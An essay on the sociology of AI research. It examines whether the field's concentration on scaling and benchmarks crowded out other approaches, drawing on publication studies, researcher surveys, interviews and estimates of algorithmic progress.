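Another objection is that priority doesn't reward some kinds of work. *Novelty versus Replicability* (2017) argues that rewarding whoever is first systematically discourages people from repeating experiments, since those who come second get little or nothing. Testing whether somebody else's model fails on unfamiliar inputs is often similar work. If so, competition for credit might spread researchers quite well across architectures and still leave too few working on robustness.

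Companies race for profit as well as credit. Suppose two companies can each attempt either an easy improvement worth $10 million, with a 90% chance of success, or a difficult invention worth $20 million, with a 20% chance. If both attempt the easy improvement, there is a 99% chance that at least one succeeds, and each can expect half of $9.9 million, or $4.95 million. A company that switched to the difficult invention could expect only $4 million, so neither switches, even though a switch by one would raise the expected value of their combined work from $9.9 million to $13 million. Economists call this business stealing, because a company counts what it takes from its rival as a gain, though society gains nothing from the transfer. The incentive to stay with the easy improvement is stronger if rivals can copy the difficult invention, as they could with the Transformer.

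### Giving up too soon

A field can also abandon a good approach because of bad luck. Two bacteriologists proposed in 1875 that bacteria cause stomach ulcers, and several researchers later saw bacteria in stomachs. In 1954 the gastroenterologist Palmer examined samples from more than 1,000 patients, using a stain that shows the relevant species poorly, and found no bacteria. Researchers largely dropped the idea for about twenty years, until Robin Warren and Barry Marshall revived it and won a Nobel Prize for showing that it was right.

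Given Palmer's study, each researcher could reasonably work on stomach acid instead. But only people who work on an approach produce evidence about it. Suppose a new method works 60% of the time and the old one 50%. There is a 6.4% chance (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4) that the first three trials of the new method all fail. If everyone sees those results and returns to the old method, nobody runs a fourth trial.

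In simulations of this problem, communities can do better when each member sees only some of the others' results, or when members start with strong convictions, because somebody then keeps working on the unpopular approach. But when both conditions hold, the community may never agree on the better approach. Diversity helps for a time, but members eventually need to settle on one approach. How much diversity helps, and the best way to preserve it, depend on the simulation's assumptions.

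This complicates Chollet's complaint about secrecy. Companies that hide their results waste effort by repeating each other's failures, but they are less likely to be discouraged from pursuing an idea by someone else's failed experiment.

### Benchmarks as a selection rule

In all these models, researchers agree on what counts as success. Benchmarks make that agreement possible in AI, and some philosophers and AI researchers think benchmarks also lead researchers to crowd into the same approach.

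In *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning*, Dotan and Milli (2020) argue that when one type of model succeeds, people change how they judge all the others. Their main example is ImageNet, a photo-classification contest that a deep-learning system won in 2012. They say the result moved researchers towards deep learning and towards testing models with plenty of data and computing power, the conditions in which deep learning does best. If researchers compare two methods on a million examples, the one that would learn more from a hundred can look worse. If researchers had put more weight on robustness, deep learning would typically have looked less impressive.

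Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly, in *Position: There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See*, that benchmarks have become a single selection rule for ideas. They borrow the biological term exaptation, which means that a trait that evolved for one purpose becomes important for another. For example, bones in the jaws of early mammals' ancestors became part of the middle ear. Ideas can also find new uses, but only if they survive long enough. Graphics chips, which engineers designed to draw images quickly, later made it practical to train large neural networks. An idea that scores badly today may also become important later, but if every conference, funder and employer uses the same scores, nobody will support it in the meantime.

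A new method also starts at a disadvantage, because the dominant one has had years of tuning and has software and chips that suit it. Proponents of the new method have to recreate much of this before anyone will regard a comparison between the two as fair. Lotfi and colleagues point out that neural approaches to machine translation existed by 1997, but that statistical methods dominated until faster computers and better training techniques made neural networks competitive.

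It is hard to say how much of that delay benchmarks caused. If neural translation needed faster computers, a more tolerant field would still have had to wait for them. Once the computers arrived, benchmarks helped show that the neural systems were better. The list of rescued ideas is also selective, since it leaves out neglected ideas that never proved useful. Lotfi and colleagues give reasons to expect some loss, but their examples don't show how large it is.

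Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *Position: Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research*, is more concerned with who can take part. He thinks reviewers treat size and complexity as signs of depth, so researchers with a simple idea feel they must attach it to a large experiment. He wants them to state what pattern the idea predicts in a real model and then look for it. For example, one theory implies that after a network classifies all its training examples correctly, further training should keep increasing the margin by which it gets them right. Researchers confirmed this on small image datasets. A student can do this kind of work without a company's computers, but she can't learn from it whether a new architecture would beat the Transformer at full scale.

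### Alignment ideas that score badly today

Lotfi and colleagues think the danger is greatest for alignment. Whether a system is aligned depends partly on criteria that people have to agree on through discussion, whereas whether it can do a task doesn't depend on who is judging. Higher benchmark scores were a fairly good sign of progress on capabilities, but nobody has established that they will be for alignment. The ideas that alignment needs might therefore look useless by present standards and disappear before anyone knows how to recognise their value.

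This is a good reason not to judge all alignment work by its scores. It's weaker evidence that the field has already lost something, because Lotfi and colleagues don't identify an alignment idea that failed in this way and later proved right. Some alignment work also has clearer measures of success than their contrast suggests. For example, developers can count how often prompt injections succeed, even if they disagree about what a perfectly aligned model would do.

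They recommend keeping benchmarks but adding other ways to judge research, places to publish work that doesn't allow direct comparison, and longer-lasting funding. *Modeling herding behavior and its risks* (Weisberg, 2013) gives some support for paying people to take risks. In its model, scientists crowd together because they are reluctant to take chances, and rewards for risky research had a small but significant effect on the community's progress. The crowding was also surprisingly persistent, so a few grants may not change much.

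### What a field gains by concentrating

The critics acknowledge much of the case for concentration. Lotfi and colleagues agree that shared tests let laboratories compare results directly and help funders see progress. When researchers share their data and code as well, others can quickly check a claim and improve on it. Diaz-Rodriguez grants that benchmark work is a good way to find out where a method works and how well. Lotfi and colleagues draw on Koch and Peterson's history of benchmarking to argue that before shared tests, rival theories coexisted with no agreed way to settle disputes between them.

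These advantages come from a common test, which researchers can share while using very different architectures. A common method also has advantages. Dotan and Milli note that as deep learning became popular, Facebook and Google built PyTorch and TensorFlow, software that made neural networks much easier to create. Fishman and Hancox-Li (2022), in *Should attention be all we need?*, report that since Transformers spread from language to images, researchers in each area have found it easier to read the other's papers.

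Fishman and Hancox-Li are less convinced by a more ambitious argument, that AI should unify around one method as physics did around a few fundamental laws. Physicists have reason to expect this to work because all matter consists of the same kinds of particles. The parallel argument for AI would be that neural networks and human minds share an underlying structure. But in 1998 one researcher proposed six minimum requirements for a biologically inspired network. The networks of the time met two, and Fishman and Hancox-Li think later ones have come little closer. Transformers had no biological inspiration. People adopted them because they worked, and that gives little reason to expect the same design to solve every problem.

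Even modest practical benefits could justify a lot of crowding. In the original example, suppose that when everyone works on A, shared tools and faster checking raise its ceiling from 80% to 83.4%. That increase alone would make putting everyone on A as good as the best split was before. The advantage disappears if a divided field could have built the same tools.

Some of these tools help dissenters too. A small group can use PyTorch to try a new kind of neural network without writing all the software itself. Such tools help less the further the new idea departs from the old one. Fishman and Hancox-Li discuss spiking networks, whose units respond only when their inputs change, as neurons in the brain do. Researchers have proposed these networks since the 1990s, and they can use much less energy. Few machine learning researchers have adopted them, largely because they are hard to run on standard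 hardware.

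## Publication and career data on what researchers work on

The claim that researchers have moved towards scaling is the easiest of the four to check, because papers leave a public record of what people chose to study. But the main studies of that record measure work on deep learning, a much broader category than scaling that also includes designing new kinds of networks and testing whether existing ones are robust. Most of the counts also stop between 2018 and 2022, so they describe the move into deep learning during the 2010s better than the rush into language models after ChatGPT.

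### The rise of deep learning

*From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) estimates how much AI researchers published on various machine-learning techniques from 1993 to 2018. For the first twenty years, no technique stayed dominant for long. Decision trees, which classify a case through a series of simple questions, gave way in the mid-1990s to support vector machines, which separate two classes by the widest possible gap. Some newer statistical models then challenged support vector machines. Neural networks had fallen out of favour by the early 2000s because they were hard to train. In 2013, the year after a neural network won the ImageNet contest, publications on deep learning rose sharply, while publications on the other techniques stayed roughly flat.

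A flat line in a growing field means a falling share, as Koch and Peterson point out. Suppose that 1,000 of a year's 10,000 AI papers are about support vector machines. If the field grows to 40,000 papers a year and 1,000 of them are still about support vector machines, the share drops from 10% to 2.5%, although nobody need have left the subject. (It is also possible that many people left and newcomers replaced them. The total would look the same.)

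Koch and Peterson go further and write that deep learning developed "at the expense of other research trajectories". That's true if the other techniques would otherwise have grown along with the field. But the field grew so fast partly because deep learning worked, which attracted many of the people and much of the money. Without deep learning, there might have been about as many papers on support vector machines as there actually were.

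Something similar has happened outside computer science. *From inference to prediction* (2026) finds that since 2015 the use of deep learning has grown faster than total research output in all four broad domains of science. The use of linear and logistic regression, older methods that researchers often use to explain data as well as predict it, has stagnated or grown more slowly than total output.

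Koch and Peterson trace AI's convergence on one technique to the 1980s, when the US government had grown tired of paying rival camps that could not show clear progress. Managers at DARPA, the American defence research agency, reorganised the field around benchmarks for tasks of military or commercial interest. Several families of methods kept competing for about 25 years. Many papers in that period plotted a method's accuracy against the number of examples it had trained on, so a method that learned quickly from little data could still look good. Later, tables that listed only accuracy replaced most of these plots.

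Deep learning then beat rival methods on accuracy. The 2012 ImageNet winner, AlexNet, closely resembled a network LeCun designed in 1989, but had 60 million parameters instead of 10,000 because its creators trained it on graphics chips. Rival methods could not benefit as much from those chips or from very large datasets. Once a paper needed record accuracy to get noticed, a researcher's safest choice was to improve the current best system slightly. Some of that work may have added very little. Diaz-Rodriguez cites evidence that random variation between training runs can be larger than the improvement a paper reports.

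*The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation* describes a feedback loop in which benchmarks favoured large neural networks, and because people found these networks hard to understand, it became harder to judge research by anything other than its benchmark scores.

The machine-learning researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson gives a more favourable account of the same events in *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023). He says that many people looked down on deep learning before ImageNet, and that without such benchmarks it might have taken many more years to win acceptance. If he's right, a benchmark drew talent to a neglected idea. Benchmarks can therefore work against an established method as well as for it, at least when a rival method does well on the kind of test that everyone already uses.

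Koch and Peterson also say that between 2017, when the Transformer appeared, and 2021 there were essentially no major innovations in the design of neural networks. They are judging results, so hundreds of researchers might still have worked on new architectures in those years without finding anything better. Koch and Peterson add that the expense of scaling has since led to real innovations in model design and training, as researchers tried to get more out of the same compute.

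### Whether AI research became less varied

A field can converge on one technique and still study a wide range of problems. In *A narrowing of AI research?*, Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2022) tried to measure variety directly. They downloaded all 1.84 million papers posted up to August 2020 on arXiv, a free online repository, then selected about 89,000 from its core AI categories and added others that used AI terms unusually often. An algorithm grouped the words in the abstracts into topics based on which words tended to occur together. After removing generic topics, they had more than 550, such as privacy, medical imaging and recommendation systems.

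They measured diversity in three ways. Let p_i be the share of research on topic i, and let d_ij be the distance between topics i and j, which is small if the two often appear in the same papers.

- Balance depends only on the shares. One version adds up p_i² over all topics, and a lower total means more diversity.
- The Rao-Stirling index adds up p_i × p_j × d_ij over all pairs of different topics. It is high when research is spread evenly over topics that have little to do with each other.
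- Weitzman's measure adds up the distances in a tree that groups similar topics together, and ignores how much research there is on each.

Suppose there are four research topics, each at a distance of 1 from the others. If each has 25% of the research, the sum of the squared shares is 0.25 and the Rao-Stirling index (counting each pair in both directions) is 0.75. If one topic grows to 70% and the others shrink to 10% each, the sum rises to 0.52 and the index falls to 0.48. Weitzman's measure stays the same because all four topics still exist.

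On the first two measures, diversity rose strongly after 2012 and stopped rising in about 2017. On Weitzman's measure, it mostly rose earlier and then levelled off. Klinger and colleagues found broadly the same pattern when they defined AI papers differently, used another topic algorithm, or took equal numbers of papers from each year. They conclude that diversity has stagnated and may have started to decline.

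This finding supports critics of scaling less than the paper's title suggests. Variety increased during the first years of the deep-learning boom, as researchers tried the technique on new problems. The increase stopped about three years before scaling became the main way to improve language models, so the shift to scaling can't have caused it to stop.

The measures also use only proportions, so Klinger and colleagues acknowledge that they may underestimate the range of ideas that a growing community explores. Topics involving symbolic methods, which represent knowledge as explicit rules and logic, lost share. Statistical methods other than deep learning also lost share, but to a lesser extent. However, 60% of the AI papers in the sample appeared after 2018, so a topic whose share halved at that point would still have produced three-quarters as many papers in under three years as in all the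 earlier years combined.

A count of topics can't show whether the lost variety was worth keeping, because it treats a promising idea that researchers dropped too early the same as a hopeless one that they dropped too late. Klinger and colleagues concede that some of the variety may have come from inertia, or from academics who lacked the skills or equipment to use newer methods.

### Companies and universities

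Klinger and colleagues then compared papers that had at least one author employed by a company with papers that had none. In repeated samples of 1,000 papers of each kind from after 2015, the company papers were less diverse on every measure. Companies did relatively more work on language, computer vision, online recommendations and advertising, and on using graphics chips efficiently. Universities did relatively more on health, law and ethics, and on methods other than deep learning.

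The difference is less clear between individual organisations. Klinger and colleagues compared companies with other institutions in a group of 188, allowing for how much each published. Only five of their 18 estimates were more than two standard errors from zero, though companies looked narrower in all five. MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon were among the narrowest institutions, alongside Google and Microsoft. The figures for single institutions are very uncertain, but they suggest a student wouldn't necessarily find a wider range of research by choosing a famous university over a company. Smaller universities may do more to sustain research on unusual topics.

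Companies were more likely than universities to publish on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model fail. This goes against the idea that companies pull people away from robustness. A researcher who left a university for Google in those years could well have done more robustness work than before.

Companies accounted for only about 10% of institutional participation in AI research, much less than universities but ten times their share in the rest of arXiv. Their influence was probably greater than this suggests. Papers with a company author received about twice as many citations as others, and the gap remained large after Klinger and colleagues controlled for topic, year and number of institutions. About 60% of company papers also had a university co-author. Companies may steer academics through these collaborations, or they may just choose academics who already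 share their interests.

Money and equipment are more likely to influence what researchers work on. Koch and Peterson report that the US government spent more than $6 billion on AI research in 2022, while Google, Microsoft and Meta spent at least $20 billion. In *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024) studied how this affected who builds large models. From 650 notable models (those that were highly cited, historically important or the best of their time), they selected the quarter that used the most compute for their period. University laboratories built about 65% of these in the early 2010s and about 10% by the early 2020s. In 2022, companies working without universities built around 81%. Of the 23 models with over a billion parameters released that year, companies alone built 16 and universities alone built one.

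The gap also exists in ordinary papers. At NeurIPS 2021, a leading machine-learning conference, teams with company members reported hardware about five times as powerful as other teams' hardware, and around 30% of company teams had better equipment than the best-equipped academic team. Besiroglu and colleagues also studied 25 large machine-learning topics from 2012 to 2021. The proportion of papers written only by academics was 1.7% lower where abstracts mentioned compute 10% more often, and 2.8% lower in language modelling.

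None of this means that there are fewer academics, or that they have all gone to work on scaling. Besiroglu and colleagues describe many of them turning to research that needs less compute, or studying models that companies have released. The gap in equipment also gives anyone who wants to train large models a strong reason to leave academia, and Koch and Peterson say that universities have become a training pipeline for industry. But a graduate who takes a job at a company may still work on the same subject. Finding out whether architecture research lost her would require comparing what she worked on before and after the move.

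Counts of papers on language models have a similar problem, because they include work that is not about scaling. According to Besiroglu and colleagues, the number of NeurIPS papers that studied BERT or its close relatives more than tripled between 2019 and 2021, to 65, or about 3% of the conference's papers. Bender and colleagues give a much higher figure, which counts citations. Neither figure measures scaling research. Many researchers took up BERT to find out what it had learned, and some used it because it was free and they could not afford to train a large model themselves. A count of language-model papers today would also include papers that use these models to study robustness or alignment.

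### Who changed direction

Totals don't show whether researchers changed subject or newcomers started with the new one. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (Bao, Lu and Li, 2026) tracked 5,359 individual researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, another leading conference, between 2003 and 2012, and followed their papers at both conferences until 2022. The study used software that represents the meaning of scientific texts to compare the titles and abstracts of each researcher's papers from a given year with those of their earlier papers. Each comparison gave a persistence score from 0 to 100, where a high score means that the researcher stayed close to their earlier work.

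The average score was about 41. After 2012, about 60% of the yearly scores fell between 25 and 50, so most people neither kept to the same topics nor switched entirely. The score doesn't measure which topics people moved to, but Bao and colleagues also found that the topics at NeurIPS and ICML grew steadily more like those at ICLR, a deep learning conference that LeCun and others founded in 2013. Much of the movement was therefore probably toward deep learning. Someone who applied deep learning to a problem she had studied for years also counts as having moved, so a low score doesn't always mean that a researcher gave up an old interest.

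Researchers who stayed close to their earlier work published more papers, but their papers ranked lower in citations. After 2013, a persistence score ten points higher was associated with about 0.28 more papers a year and a citation rank about 1.8 percentile points lower among papers from the same conference and year. The difference in citation rank was close to zero until 2015 and grew over the following years.

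That is a reason to move, but not a strong one. A researcher whose score was 20 points higher would typically have slipped from, say, the 50th percentile to between the 46th and 47th. The full statistical model, which also accounts for co-authors and past success, explains only about 3% of the variation in citation rank. Bao and colleagues also matched 926 pairs of more and less persistent researchers who had similar records before 2013. The more persistent ones published about 0.84 more papers a year. Their citation rank was about one point lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

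Citations are also a poor guide to whether the move was wise. When more people work on a subject, there are more people to cite papers on it, whether or not they were right to choose it. Bao and colleagues tested for this by comparing papers on the same topic in the same year, and about four-fifths of the penalty remained. They say they still can't fully separate a paper's quality from the conferences' preferences. Someone whose method proves valuable in 2035 could also have ranked low throughout the period they studied.

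For each extra paper that a researcher had published in the previous year, her persistence score was about three points higher, and members of long-standing teams also tended to persist. Bao and colleagues think this may have been sensible, since persistence kept up their output. This pattern only loosely fits the critics' picture of ambitious younger people chasing the new method, because the researchers in the study had on average been publishing for more than a decade when deep learning took off in 2013. The study also excludes anyone who first published at these conferences after 2012, including nearly all the young people whom critics of scaling worry about today.

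Researchers who had stuck closely to their subjects before 2013 were not clearly more likely than others in the group to disappear from the data, so there is no clear sign that the conferences drove out people who kept to older methods. Those who disappeared had mostly published less and attracted fewer citations. The number of researchers from the group with a paper in a given year fell from 1,398 in 2012 to 588 in 2015, then gradually recovered. Some of that fall comes from how Bao and colleagues chose the group, since everyone in it had to have published by 2012 but nobody had to publish afterwards.

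Bao and colleagues suggest that those who moved furthest may have had skills that transferred well to deep learning. If so, others would not have done as well by following them. It's also hard to say what the movers would have done if deep learning had failed. Some might have developed a rival to it, but others might have kept making small improvements to support vector machines or left AI for finance.

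### Counting work on safety and robustness

The available counts suggest that research on robustness and alignment has grown, whereas one might expect it to have shrunk if scaling had drawn people away. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of datasets for testing the safety of AI systems, which found that about 46% dated from 2023. Another fifteen appeared in the first two months of 2024.

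These figures cover only safety researchers who publish tests. They leave out people who train models to resist attacks or study how networks work internally, unless those people also publish a test. The survey may also count some datasets that measure progress in scaling rather than in safety. Eriksson and colleagues point to evidence that scores on many safety benchmarks correlate with a model's general ability, so a developer could improve on such a test just by training a larger model.

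The arXiv data cover a longer period and a broader category of work. Klinger and colleagues found that topics typical of arXiv's cryptography and security category had gained share within AI research since the mid-2010s, partly because of growing interest in adversarial attacks. So research on robustness, or at least on adversarial attacks, seems to have grown faster than AI research as a whole, which was itself growing very fast. But the category also includes privacy and ordinary computer security. The data also stop in 2020, so they don't show whether robustness kept its share once companies began to spend billions on language models.

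Counting people would be more useful than counting papers, because companies don't publish all their work and one person may write ten papers a year. But, as with scaling, the result would depend on the definition. A narrow definition of "alignment researcher" might include only people whose main aim is to keep very capable future systems under control, which would leave out most people who study adversarial examples. A broad definition might include everyone who trains chatbots on human feedback, including a large part of the product staff at OpenAI or Google.

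## Surveys and first-hand accounts

Publication records show what researchers worked on, but only the researchers can say why they chose it and whether they thought it was a good use of their time. Most respondents to the two main surveys had doubts about scaling, but nobody asked them whether a particular researcher would have achieved more elsewhere.

### Language researchers in 2022

Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) surveyed researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language, in May and June 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* reports answers from 327 people who had co-authored at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years, about 5% of everyone who qualified. Some 73% of the respondents worked in academia and 22% in industry. 58% were from the United States, compared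 with 35% of the members of the field's main professional association, and 37% had heard about the survey on Twitter.

Respondents said whether they agreed with a series of statements and predicted how many of their colleagues would agree. The percentages below exclude people who took no side.

| Statement | Agreed | Average prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing techniques will be enough to solve practically any important problem in NLP | 17% | 47% |
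| The field focuses too much on scale | 72% | 58% |
| The field focuses too much on benchmarks | 88% | 65% |
| The field should draw more on neighbouring sciences | 82% | 53% |

The first statement is so strong that even someone who thought scaling would solve nine-tenths of the important problems should have disagreed with it, so the 17% agreement is weak evidence about whether scaling research is worth doing. In the same survey, 57% agreed that recent large-scale models were significant steps towards AGI. If the same people answered both questions, at least 29% agreed with this and also thought that the field focused too much on scale.

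The 72% result is closer to the critics' charge, but it doesn't show that respondents wanted more people to design architectures. Michael and colleagues also asked whether most of the previous five years' work in each of four research areas, including model architectures, was on the wrong track. Between 37% and 50% said yes for each area. When respondents picked the most likely source of the next decade's most influential advances, the most popular answer, with 33%, was better ways of formulating problems and designing tasks, ahead of both better algorithms and more hardware and data.

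### Misjudging colleagues

Respondents thought their colleagues were much keener on scaling than they actually were. The 30-point gap on the first statement was the largest in the survey. Some of it may come from respondents having to choose one of five bands, such as 40–60%. Someone with no idea would probably choose the middle one, which pulls the average towards 50%, and all four predictions in the table are closer to 50% than the true figures are. But that can't be the whole explanation, because half of the respondents agreed that explicit linguistic structure would be necessary for some important problems, and the average prediction was at least 12 points lower.

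Michael and colleagues point out that an early-career researcher may avoid a topic she thinks is important because she believes the community doesn't value it. Students could then crowd into scaling to please reviewers who would have preferred something else, even if most people in the field dislike the crowding. However, the survey had no question about whether anyone had dropped a topic for this reason. Reviewers may also act differently from how they answer surveys. Someone can believe the field cares too much about benchmarks and still reject a paper for its low scores.

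Although 82% of respondents wanted to draw more on sciences such as linguistics and psychology, few of them were doing it. Michael and colleagues suggest that the 82% may partly reflect wishful thinking, because few people know how to get useful results that way. If so, moving researchers out of scaling would achieve little until somebody had worked out what they should do instead.

### The AAAI survey

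The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) surveyed 475 people for its presidential panel's report on the future of AI research. About a fifth were students, 67% gave academia as their main affiliation, and 19% worked in corporate research. According to Teun van der Weij's online summary, 76% thought scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to achieve AGI. Fortune (2025) presented this finding as support for LeCun, and Gizmodo reported that hundreds of researchers thought the field was pursuing AGI the wrong way.

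The 76% may come from far fewer than 475 people, because respondents chose which topics to answer questions about. Slightly over 55% of them answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on embodied AI (AI with a physical body, such as a robot). If a similar share answered the questions on AGI, the 76% would come from roughly 150 to 260 people.

People also tended to answer questions about their own subject. Of those who answered on reasoning, 79% said it was relevant to their research, and 62% thought human-level reasoning would require symbolic techniques for at least half of the work. Of those who answered on embodied AI, 74% said it was relevant to their research, and 75% said embodiment was important for the future of AI research. AAAI warns about this self-selection. Researchers may have chosen these subjects because they believed in them, or come to believe in them after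 years of work, and the survey can't show which.

"Current approaches" is also vague. One respondent might have been thinking only of larger pre-training runs, while another also had reinforcement learning in mind.

A researcher who is certain that scaling won't lead to AGI may still think it worthwhile. According to van der Weij, 77% of respondents put designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits ahead of pursuing AGI directly. They could think a larger model worth building if it helps translators or chemists, even if it brings AGI no closer.

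About 58% of those who answered the part on ethics and safety were concerned about a lack of resources for research on AI ethics. One respondent complained that students graduate and do "exactly the opposite of what the world needs right now". This is close to the claim that young talent is going to waste, but the respondent didn't mention scaling and may have had some other kind of job in mind.

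### How people changed subject

Quanta Magazine (2025) interviewed 19 current and former NLP researchers about the years when language models took over their field. Most of them still have good jobs in or near AI, so the interviews probably underrepresent people who gave up.

Anna Rogers was a postdoctoral researcher when Google released BERT in 2018. Her group decided it had to work on BERT because everyone else was. She remembers thinking, "Who am I to say that the field is wrong?" and went along with it.

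Nazneen Rajani, who worked at Hugging Face, had less choice. The company hosts openly available models, and its researchers had mostly followed their own interests. Within weeks of ChatGPT's release, her manager told her that the company had fired some of the research team and that everyone else would work on either pre-training or post-training. *Are large language models worth it?* (Carlini, 2025) quotes a similar story from Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*. At the Chinese company Baidu, employees using AI to look for new drugs had to suspend their research and give up their chips so that the company could build a rival to ChatGPT. The chatbot clearly displaced drug research there, though nobody knows whether the project would have found any drugs.

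Other researchers found that a language model could already do what they were working on. Christopher Callison-Burch, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, tried OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 and realised he could probably reproduce in a month what had taken one of his doctoral students five years. Thomas McCoy, a linguist at Yale, says this happened to entire types of research with ChatGPT. Liam Dugan, then a student himself, says doctoral students who had already started their dissertations had to change direction sharply, and some formed support groups. Nobody he knew left, but some dragged their feet or became cynical.

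These students lost a lot of time, but their experience fits Sutton's complaint at least as well as it fits his opponents'. If a general model could do a task almost immediately, the years to regret are those people spent building a special system for it. Some of those dissertations may still have taught us something about language that a working chatbot doesn't, and the students learned how to do research.

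### Who gained

Rajani was unhappy about the change at Hugging Face, but working out how to reproduce ChatGPT with open-source tools helped her raise money for her own company. Kalika Bali, at Microsoft Research India, found a new problem to work on. After ChatGPT's release, people in India planned to let models work in English and translate the results. Bali saw that this would fail when, for example, a maths problem involved dividing a key lime pie, which most people in India have never heard of. She became more interested in how a model could handle such cultural differences itself.

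Alignment research also gained people. Julian Michael, the lead author of the 2022 survey, found the race to beat benchmarks with bigger models uninteresting, and he now works on alignment. His co-author Samuel Bowman used to check results submitted to a benchmark's leaderboard, and noticed that more and more of them came from applying old or simple ideas at a larger scale. He concluded that the models would become powerful and the stakes would rise, and he now works at Anthropic. Two people are too few to show a trend, but in Michael's case the success of scaling seems to have pushed a talented researcher towards alignment.

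Yejin Choi, a computer scientist now at Stanford, had a discouraging experience working on the limits of language models. In late 2023 she showed that the latest GPT models, which seemed good at multiplication, became very bad at it when the numbers had three or four digits. People who had done no experiments themselves asked whether she had done hers correctly, which had never happened to her before. She made these limits her main subject in 2024, but she didn't want to be only a naysayer and has since been thinking about other problems. If her experience is common, hostility to embarrassing results may drive people away from robustness work even when no company is trying to hire them.

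Dugan remembers walking through a leading NLP conference in December 2023 and seeing nothing but papers on prompting and evaluating language models. He felt there were more people there than good research ideas. His account supports the claim that an extra researcher adds little, but only for research on finished models, which doesn't require the computing power to train one. McCoy makes a related complaint that researchers have become "LLM-ologists" who test systems without access to the training data.

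McCoy would get the most joy from studying grammar and human cognition, but he works on AI because he thinks it is one of the most useful things he can do with his skills. He may be wrong, but he has weighed the opportunity cost and chosen AI.

### Asking people to switch

Nicholas Carlini first made his argument in a keynote at the Conference on Language Models in October 2025. He had skimmed that year's papers and estimated that roughly 80% were about making language models better and 10% to 20% had something to do with safety, depending on how generously he counted. The proportions had been about the same the year before. He told the audience that if things went badly over the next five years, it wouldn't be because too few people had worked on improving the models, and he wanted more of them to work on the risks.

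Carlini's 80% isn't a measure of scaling research, because a paper proposing a new architecture for language models would also count as making them better. He works at Anthropic and told his audience that he would benefit financially if language models succeeded. His plea for more work on their harms is therefore not obviously self-interested, although he was asking people to join his own line of research.

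He had spent most of the previous decade on robustness, especially adversarial examples. In his standard demonstration, he changed a photo of a cat so slightly that a person wouldn't notice, and a model then labelled it guacamole. He doesn't regret those years, because he thinks researchers learned a lot. But he now says they didn't really have to worry about this particular problem, so robustness research can also direct talent to the wrong place.

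Carlini now spends about half his time on risks that he would once have called science fiction, such as models that can carry out cyberattacks. His background in security makes him well suited to this. He says that people are not interchangeable and that he doesn't know how to do effective research on misalignment. An engineer skilled at running large training jobs might have the same difficulty, so each person who leaves scaling may not be an equal gain for alignment.

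### Opinions and interests

Academics may favour research they have the computing power to do. Klyman, Bao and colleagues (2024), in *Expanding Academia’s Role in Public Sector AI*, put companies' computing power at over 1,000 times that of universities. A professor who thinks the field focuses too much on scale may be right, but she would also benefit if that focus shifted. Company researchers have the opposite incentive. Tal Linzen, who works at both New York University and Google, told Quanta Magazine that it's confusing to pretend to have a scientific conversation when some participants have a stake in a company that may be worth $50 billion.

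Michael and colleagues found that 82% of respondents in academia agreed that private firms had too much influence on the field, compared with 58% in industry. Even in industry, then, a majority criticised the influence of firms like their own employers. If half the sample had come from each group, about 70% would have agreed, so the overall majority didn't depend on the large number of academics. Respondents who held this view were more likely to say that the field focused too much on scale (the correlation was 0.43). Some may object to corporate influence because it promotes scaling, and others may dislike scaling because companies do it.

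Researchers have also been poor at predicting what scaling would do. McCoy remembers that in 2017 his research team discussed whether to look into Transformers and decided they were "clearly just a flash in the pan". Christopher Potts, a linguist at Stanford, set out to show his group that GPT-3 was a party trick and had to admit it was much more. Dugan read the 2022 survey a few months before ChatGPT appeared and thought the people who believed in scaling sounded like "nutcases". These misjudgments are a reason not to put too much weight on the 76% who doubt that scaling will lead to AGI. However, Quanta Magazine interviewed people from a field that scaling had overturned, who were bound to have more memories like these than researchers in, say, robotics, where language models have changed less.

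## How much progress came from compute and how much from new methods

Researchers have often misjudged what scaling would achieve, so several groups have tried to measure how much past progress came from compute and how much from better methods. Their estimates differ greatly. None counted how many people worked on each, so the results are only indirect evidence of whether talent was wasted. But they give some idea of how much new architectures have helped and whether that benefit depended on scaling.

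### Compute-equivalent gain

The usual measure of progress from new methods is compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a new method cuts the compute needed to reach the same performance. If an old method needs 10^22 FLOP to reach a certain loss and a new one needs 10^21, the gain is 10. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2017 Transformer that translated English to French as well as a 2014 system that had used 61 times as much compute.

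Gains multiply, so people usually compare them by their logarithms. If methods have improved a thousandfold in total, a single tenfold gain counts as a third of the improvement, because three tenfold gains multiply to a thousandfold gain.

### Estimates from published models

Ho and colleagues collected test results for more than 200 language models from 2012 to 2023. They took a scaling law like Chinchilla's and let each parameter and each token become more productive as the years passed:

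L = A/(N × e^(gY))^a + B/(D × e^(hY))^b

Y is the number of years since a starting date, and g and h are the rates of improvement. They left out the irreducible loss E because their data were too noisy to estimate it. In their preferred fit, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Extended over 2014 to 2023, their estimates imply that better methods gave about a 22,000-fold gain. They estimate that compute grew about a millionfold, though Gundlach and colleagues describe the growth as seven orders of magnitude (ten-millionfold). With the millionfold figure, compute accounts for 58% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale.

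Ho and colleagues also estimated that new methods accounted for about 41% of the improvement from a 2012 network to a 2016 LSTM, but only 7% of the improvement from a 2018 Transformer to GPT-3.

Ho and colleagues think that drop happened mainly because compute grew even faster than methods improved. When they compared the pace of improvement in methods before and after various years from 2016 to 2020, their central estimate was faster afterwards in every case. The difference was usually small, but it was large when they took 2017 as the dividing line. However, their test could easily have missed a modest slowdown, and their data cover only a few years of the period when scaling dominated.

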